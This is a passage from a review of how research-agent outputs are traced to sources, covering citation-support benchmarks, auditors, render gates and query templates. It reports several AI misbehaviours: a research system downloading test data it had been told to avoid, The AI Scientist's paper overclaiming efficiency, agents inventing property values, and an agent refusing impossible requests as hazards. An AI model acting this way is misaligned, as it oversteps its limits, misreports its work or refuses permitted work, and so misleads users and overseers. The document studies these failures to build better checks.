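In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the first two levels. They gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions. A parser split each resulting report into sentences and matched them with their citations, and a program fetched every cited page. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. The table shows eight of the models, with all figures in percent.

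| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Someone who spot-checks a few links will nearly always find a working page on the right topic and may wrongly conclude that the claims are sound.

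When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. The rates for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout.

The method may understate support. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant the citation to cover. The relevance judge also received only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the same limit applied to the support check, it would have missed evidence further down. Judge models can also overstate support. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a judge and a human agreed on 20 of 24 claim–citation pairs, and the judge was more lenient on the other four.

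Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent and another where the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The rate evidently depends heavily on the questions and scoring, so no single number describes research agents in general.

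The most useful measurements for delegation come from Hirsch, Wan and colleagues' *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). They tested three open-source research systems in which an orchestrator, much like a supervisor, writes the report from other agents' notes. They counted a sentence as a failure if it needed a citation and had none, or if its citations didn't support it. By this measure, Nvidia's AI-Q supported 58.7 percent of its sentences, MS-Agent 28.5 percent and TrajectoryKit, which runs a much smaller model, 7.1 percent.

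Hirsch and colleagues then traced each failure back through the agents. At each agent, a judge model checked whether the sentence followed from what that agent had received and whether the agent had carried the citations forward. The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of 50 sampled sentences. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the failures arose at the orchestrator, and most of those were lost or incomplete citations, not false statements. The method works backward from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault, so if both the orchestrator and an earlier agent erred, it attributes the failure to the orchestrator.

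The research agents' notes were also poor. In AI-Q, 70.8 percent of the sampled sentences in these notes had a mistake, compared with 3.8 percent of the snippets that another agent had copied from single pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes. Across 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and citation precision, which measures whether the citations given are sound, rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. The gain in supported sentences could be chance, because the standard errors on those two figures are about 4 points each, but the gain in precision is more convincing. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information improved the share of supported sentences about as much and precision somewhat less.

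### Identifying the exact record

Checking a number requires more than finding it somewhere in the source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. A program that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed values.

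Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label each matching value in the files. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

where C is the set of content words around the claim and E is the set of words labeling the value. If C has nine words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3/(√10 · 3), or 0.32. The checker then repeats the comparison with up to ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the claim only if the score is at least 0.12 and none of the false values does as well.

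The text of one paper and a results file both labeled the value 0.8749 as an entropy, and the checker certified it. The value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in another agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it. Human annotators agreed in both cases.

The checker certified 85 claims, and annotators judged 78 of them traceable. But those 85 were only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A failed check is therefore a reason for a person to review the claim, but it is poor evidence that the number is false. A language model given the same evidence found more of the traceable claims than the checker did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

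A database specialist avoids much of this difficulty because the server returns each value with a record ID and a field name. If the system keeps only "0.1000", someone has to work out later which record and field it came from.

Papers have no such fields, so a literature specialist has to create the link itself. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The assistant links each paper to the facts a model has extracted from it, and each fact to the passage it came from. Every new link starts as "proposed", and a human reviewer changes it to "accepted" or "rejected". The system records the reviewer's name and the time of the decision. Searches rank accepted links above proposed ones and put rejected ones last.

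When the model quotes a paper, TASCopilot uses software to find the passage and stores the original text with its character positions, rather than the model's version. If the software can't find the passage, it flags the fact for review.

Two of the paper's authors reviewed 334 of the 492 facts extracted from 33 papers. The model had marked 268 of these as supported:

| Reviewers' verdict | Facts | Share |
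|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a sound citation | 186 | 69% |
| Correct value, but a defective citation | 27 | 10% |
| Wrong field, too vague or unsupported | 55 | 21% |

The 27 defective citations included quotations attributed to the wrong part of the right paper or stitched together from separate fragments. Searching the text for the quotation caught 19 of the 41 citation defects among all the reviewed facts.

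Jacobson and colleagues rewrote the model's instructions to require, for every fact, a short exact quotation and the name of the material described. In a new random sample, 56 of 59 facts were correct with a sound citation. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the reviewers had started with flagged facts the first time. In two of the remaining errors, the quotation was exact but didn't support the fact, because the model had filed it under the wrong heading. For example, it recorded a strain applied to a sample as the sample's form.

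### Replaying a value

Penkov and Shen went further and tried to make individual numbers replayable in a materials laboratory's notebook, where both researchers and language-model agents write. The notebook originally stored instrument files and numerical results under the same sample, without linking the numbers to their files.

Of 26 values that people had entered by hand, 13 matched what the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, 4 differed and 9 had no counterpart. In one study, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the file gave 8.97. The notebook couldn't show whether the file had changed, the software had changed, or someone had selected different measurements. In two studies, by contrast, agents named the source file for every number they reported, but only in free text, and they put none of their results in the table of values.

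In the new design, every value has one of four kinds of source:

- **Reader.** Software extracted the value from a file. The record holds the file's ID, the program and its version, the name of the extracted quantity, and any selection that someone made, such as the two areas on a surface scan.
- **Derived.** The server calculated the value from others. The record holds the formula, its version and the inputs.
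- **Manual.** A person typed the value or edited an extracted one.
- **Unknown.** Whoever wrote the value gave no source.

For example, the notebook calculates the wear rate of a coating as

K = A / (2FN)

where A is the average cross-section of the worn track, F is the force and N is the number of cycles. In one test, three measured areas averaged 5.98 × 10⁻³ square millimeters, the force was 9.81 newtons and there were 1,000 cycles, which gives 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimeter. A program called a drift check can extract the inputs from their files again, repeat the calculation and flag any difference.

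Agents recorded two new studies in this way, with 46 values, and the drift check found no changes. A separate script that didn't use the notebook's extraction software closely reproduced 44 of the values and came within 4 and 10 percent of the other two. The drift check ran the same programs on the same files, so its clean result shows that replay works but not how often it would catch an outdated number in daily use. The notebook also overwrites old values when someone edits them, which leaves a gap in its own history. (Penkov owns the company that develops it.)

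Penkov and Shen compared the notebook with five other research-data systems and found that none linked an individual number to both its source file and the version of the program that extracted it.

Broader research claims are much harder to recheck automatically than single values. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tried to link 243 claims to executable checks and succeeded for 54. The checks were conclusive for 40 of those claims, of which 32 held and eight failed. A database lookup should be easier to recheck because its query and result are already structured.

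### A complete record of a wrong inference

A complete record can still document a mistake. The log of LLaMP's run on silicon and oxygen compounds contains every request, query and response, but the final answer is unsupported.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes the same point about proofs, simulations and statistical analyses. A program may run successfully and still fail to establish the claim that cites it, because the claim concerns a different population or assumes different conditions. Somebody has to compare each claim with the program it cites, and agreement between several AI systems doesn't replace that comparison.

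A good record lets readers find the mistake. They can spot the mismatched material IDs in LLaMP's log, but with only the final answer they would have had to repeat the search.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how much a record helps. They took 50 claims from their research system's work, altered 25 to exaggerate the results, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that were actually altered. The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report.

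The organization of the record also mattered. Auditors did worse with the records of two other systems, even though those records often contained the evidence. In one case, a report had raised a data-coverage figure from 44.3 to 58.7 percent, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors they had inserted into a paper. Four people had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the full record and an AI auditor, and found an average of 3.50 each. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few people, and because the second group had both the record and the auditor, their effects can't be separated.

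These inserted errors all contradicted something in the record, which makes them easier to find than a wrong inference from correct data. But an auditor also used the record to find a real problem, tracing some suspiciously convenient predictions to a download of test data that the system had been told to avoid. Queen and colleagues restored a saved state from before the download, blocked access to the data and reran the later work.

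Finding a wrong inference can still take a lot of work. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from *The AI Scientist*, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It tried to make training neural networks more efficient, but its method used 23 percent more computation and took 18 percent longer. Its paper still reported better efficiency, because accuracy had risen. The logs contained the figures that refuted this claim, but independent evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had gone wrong.

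## Blocking statements that have no source

Developers can instruct a model to give sources, or they can write software that withholds any statement without one. A model can ignore the instruction, but it can't skip software that checks its finished answer and controls what the user sees. LLaMP's supervisor, for example, was told to criticize its specialists' reports but still answered from a report on the wrong materials. The fourth premise of the case for delegation requires this kind of software, because the system has to withhold any statement it can't trace to a source.

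### Crystalyse's render gate

Nduma, Park and Walsh (2025), in *Crystalyse*, describe a materials-design agent from Imperial College London that combines instructions with enforcement. The agent has four sets of tools, which check whether a chemical formula is plausible, generate crystal structures, estimate their energies, and compare those energies with known materials. It has three layers of protection against invented numbers:

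1. **Instructions.** The prompt tells the model to compute a property with a tool or decline to give it.
2. **Records.** Software stores each value a tool returns with its unit, the tool's name, the time, and an artifact hash. The hash is a fingerprint of the tool's output that changes if anyone alters the output.
3. **Render gate.** A program scans the finished answer and looks for each numerical property among the stored values.

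Only the gate can withhold anything. According to the paper and CrystaLyse's *Render Gate System Documentation*, it works roughly like this:

1. Find every number in the answer.
2. Use the surrounding words to classify each number as a material property, a derived value, a value from the literature, a statistic, general context or unknown. About 50 terms, such as "band gap" and "density", indicate a material property.
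3. For each material property, search the stored values for one within 0.001 of it.
4. If there is a match, display the number. If not, withhold it or log a warning, depending on the settings.
5. Let statistics, context and literature values through. Derived values should also pass if they come with a formula and sourced inputs.

Suppose the energy tool returns −2.345 electronvolts (eV) per atom for LiCoO2, a battery material, and the agent writes, "LiCoO2 has a formation energy of −2.345 eV per atom, a capacity of 274 mAh/g and a band gap of 2.1 eV." The agent calculated the capacity by dividing 26,801 by the compound's molar mass of 97.87 and invented the band gap.

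| Number | Origin | What the gate should do | What the 2025 version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.345 | Tool output | Display it | Finds the match and displays it |
| 274 | Correct calculation | Display it with the formula and inputs | Flags it as an unsourced property, but displays it |
| 2.1 | Invented | Withhold it | Flags it as an unsourced property, but displays it |

A correctly calculated number gets the same flag as an invented one because the software stores only what tools return directly, so the gate can't trace a calculated number back to its inputs. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user asks for a new battery material with its capacity and voltage. Both values are calculated, so a gate that blocked every flagged number would probably withhold both.

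Rounding causes a similar problem. If a tool returns −4.5365 and the agent writes −4.54, the difference is 0.0035, which is too large to count as a match.

The gate can also be too lenient. According to the documentation, words such as "typically" and "roughly" suggest general context, and "according to" suggests a literature value. If the agent had written that the band gap is "typically around 2.1 eV", the invented number might have passed. Under the documented rules, the gate recognizes a citation by its wording, and no step opens the cited record.

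### What the Crystalyse tests measured

Nduma and colleagues report that enforcing provenance "eliminated" hallucinated material properties. In the same sentence, they cite a rise from 57 to 86 percent (16 to 24 of 28) on adversarial prompts over four versions of the agent's instructions. The prompts also tested whether the agent refused to design dangerous materials, helped with legitimate safety work, considered sustainability, and handled impossible requests such as a negative absolute temperature.

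Much of the improvement came from changes unrelated to sources. The second version of the instructions raised the refusal rate for explicitly dangerous requests from 12 to 62 percent and reduced hallucinations by about 35 percent. But the agent failed every physically impossible request because it treated them as safety hazards. The fourth version fixed this by distinguishing the two kinds of request. Nduma and colleagues refined the instructions using the same 28 prompts, so the final score probably overstates how well the agent would do on new ones.

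The gate was only logging violations, so it can't have caused the rise by blocking numbers. Nduma and colleagues explain in their methods section that they want to refine its rules before letting it block anything. The documentation describes a setting that turns on blocking, but the published results don't include a test of it.

In another check, on eight scenarios, the gate raised eight flags, all of them false alarms. The causes included a zero written as "+0" and numbers in chemical formulas that the gate treated as properties. Every material property in those answers came from a tool, so the test had no invented numbers and doesn't show whether the gate can detect them.

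A test on 50 prompts was more encouraging. None of the agent's responses contained a direct material property without a source, although seven contained some other unsourced number, such as a derived value. With only 50 responses, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The result also relies on the gate's own classification, so an invented property that the gate misclassified as context wouldn't count as a failure.

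CrystaLyse's documentation seems to misreport this test. It gives 14 percent unsourced properties as a baseline and zero with the gate, which looks like a before-and-after comparison. In the paper, both percentages come from the same 50 responses, and the 14 percent refers to the seven responses that contained other kinds of numbers.

One of the paper's demonstrations may contain a property value that has no source. Asked for a lead-free material for indoor solar cells, the agent proposed Cs2AgBiBr6, a known compound, with a bandgap of 1.95 eV. Nduma and colleagues describe four tool sets, none of which calculates bandgaps, and acknowledge that electronic properties would require additional models. The value may well be right, but it probably came from the language model's training.

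Crystalyse's records have gaps too. In a sample run from its audit trail documentation, the materials catalog listed 16 structures but omitted the energies the tools had calculated. The software that builds the catalog couldn't find energies nested deep in the tool output. The raw output was still on file, so no data was lost. But a gate that checked statements against stored values with the same gap would flag correct energies as unsourced.

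### Attaching a reference to each number

Crystalyse's gate has to infer what a number means from the wording. Solatorio (2025) proposes in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* that the model attach a reference to each number instead. In this protocol, developed at the World Bank, a data server gives every value an ID and stores it with its unit, date and subject, such as a country. The model writes the number inside a tag containing the ID. The program that displays the answer then compares the number with the stored value and marks it as verified only if they match.

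Numbers are unverified by default. If the model omits the tag or makes up an ID, the number appears without the verification mark or with a warning. The model can't produce the mark by writing "verified" in its answer, because the display program determines the status from the stored data.

Developers choose how closely the numbers must match. In Solatorio's example, the server returned 5.69201612823412 percent for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, and the model wrote 5.69. A rule requiring exact equality produced a warning. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted 5.69, and one that allowed rounding to whole numbers would also accept 6. Stricter rules leave more correct numbers unverified, but they never verify more wrong ones.

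Solatorio proves that every verified number matches a stored value under the chosen rule, a result that follows almost directly from the design. The proof doesn't cover the words around the number. A model could tag the Philippine figure correctly but write "Vietnam" beside it, and the number would still match. The protocol also doesn't yet handle derived values, and it depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio reports only that early experiments suggest models can add them reasonably often.

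The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes a more thorough system, still under development, for DREAMS, a team of agents that runs materials simulations. Only a tool call can create a record with a reference ID, and every number in a report must cite such a record. The agents must also use a tool for calculations, so each derived value gets its own record with links to its inputs. For settings that a person has marked as sensitive, software checks that the cited record exists and contains the same value. A judge model then assesses whether the record is appropriate for that use.

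Unlike the Crystalyse tests, the tests of this judge included fabrications. The developers wrote 83 of them, such as a made-up number passed through a calculator to give it a record, and 62 legitimate cases. They tried five models as the judge and ran each case three times. Claude Fable 5 approved three fabrications and flagged one legitimate case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved one and flagged ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved seven and flagged eight.

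These are good results, but the developers used the same cases to tune the judge's rules, so the judge may make more mistakes on new ones. False alarms also matter more when fabrications are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reported values are fabricated. At the rates in the test, Fable 5 would catch nine or ten of them and flag about 16 legitimate values. Sonnet 4.6 would catch about the same number but flag about 160 legitimate values. If the system withheld everything the judge flagged, users would lose more legitimate values than fabricated ones with either model.

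### What delegation can add

Crystalyse is a single agent, so enforcement doesn't require delegation. Nduma and colleagues argue that one agent is usually enough unless a task needs a lot of specialized work in parallel, because teams use more tokens and often fail to coordinate. But they don't test Crystalyse against a team.

Delegation makes it natural to give each agent different permissions. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system in which a supervisor assigns tasks to specialists called workers. Its software sorts tools into search, computation and file tools. In strict mode, each worker receives only the tools its role permits. A research worker therefore can't start a computationally intensive docking simulation, which predicts how a molecule binds to a protein, even if it ignores its instructions. A permissive mode for debugging gives every worker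 all the tools.

These limits could make provenance more reliable. If a worker has only read-only database tools, every tool output in its log came from a database, so a simulated value can't pass as a retrieved one. A gate could also check a number credited to one specialist against only that specialist's records, which would reduce accidental matches. A gate that checks only the numbers in an answer wouldn't detect a missing result, but a supervisor can help with this. In DREAMS, the supervisor specifies in advance which results a report must include, so another agent can't leave out an inconvenient one unnoticed.

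A worker that can only search a protein database can still add a number from memory to its report, so the system also needs a gate that blocks statements with no source. Cao and colleagues also found that computation workers running open models often invented parameters or used the wrong data types in tool calls. Developers could give a single agent some of the same protection that restricted tools give workers by changing its list of tools at each stage.

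Mozi's test results don't show how much the limits help. With the larger of two Qwen models, Mozi classified 33 of 54 drug-discovery cases correctly, compared with 20 for Biomni, another biomedical agent, using the same model. With the smaller model, Mozi classified 25 correctly and Biomni 23. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these scores reflect the combined effects of the model's knowledge, tool quality and agent coordination. They don't compare strict mode with permissive mode, which would be a more direct test.

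### Errors that pass a gate

A gate can confirm that a tool returned a number by finding a matching tool output, but the answer can still be wrong in several ways.

**The value belongs to another material.** The stiffness in LLaMP's answer about silicon and oxygen compounds belonged to the wrong material, but a gate would have displayed it because the number came from the database. Crystalyse's gate could fail in a related way, because its lookup function takes the material's name only as an optional input and doesn't take the property's name.

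Accidental matches become more likely as the system stores more values. A typical session contains 10,000 values, according to CrystaLyse's documentation. If those were spread at random over a range of 20 units, and the gate accepted any number within 0.001 of a stored value, an invented number in that range would match at least one 63 percent of the time. Real values cluster, so the actual rate could be higher or lower. Including the material, property and unit in the search would prevent most of these matches.

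Crystalyse's gate examines only numbers, so it misses faulty reasoning that leads to false conclusions in words, such as a claim that a material is magnetic or easy to make. A judge model can look for such errors, but it can also make mistakes.

**The source is wrong.** An agent that reported the Materials Project's mistaken bandgap of zero would have had a perfect match.

### Fixing the queries in advance

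Developers can restrict the model's queries instead of checking its answer afterwards. With a fixed query template, the model only fills in blanks, such as a drug's name, so it can't invent a field or a link between records.

*Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested templates on 40 pharmacology questions. Its data is in knowledge graphs, which are databases of things such as drugs and genes and the links between them.

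| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-4o writes the query | 34 of 40 |
| Fixed templates | 39 of 40 |

Three of the six failures with free queries came from links that don't exist in the database, an error that templates rule out. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru list another of the six as a correct empty result, so the real gap between free queries and templates may be slightly smaller. Both authors work for the company behind the database.

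The test may have made templates look easier to use than they are. It recorded no tokens for them, which suggests that a program called each template directly, with the blanks already filled in correctly. In normal use, a model has to choose the template and can choose the wrong one. In an apparent example from the paper, the agent tries to find the pathways (chains of reactions in a cell) that involve the protein TP53 by calling a tool described as listing the proteins in a pathway.

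The main drawback of templates, which Makarov and colleagues found to be perfectly accurate, is limited coverage. A system limited to templates must refuse any question that its developers didn't anticipate, even if the answer is in the database. It can also fail on anticipated questions if the records are incomplete or inconsistent. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ran 81 prewritten queries across a larger collection of graphs, 17 returned nothing because of gaps in the sources, such as diseases coded under different systems.

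*VISTA Architect* (2026) shows how much coverage can vary within one set of records. The system prepares information for meetings where specialists discuss cancer patients. When its developers ran fixed queries on the records of 30 patients, they found drug treatments for all 30, a recent chest scan report for 26, and driver mutations (the genetic changes that drive a cancer's growth) for only 22. Clinicians may record these mutations under several gene names or only in written notes.

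Some of the other eight patients may have had no recorded mutation, but the query result doesn't distinguish them from patients whose mutations the query missed. If a system reported "no driver mutations" for all eight, the statement could be false even though it came from a real query. The system should report that the query found nothing, and it could then let an agent search the written notes. That would recover some of the missing answers but also bring back the risk of error that the templates were supposed to remove.
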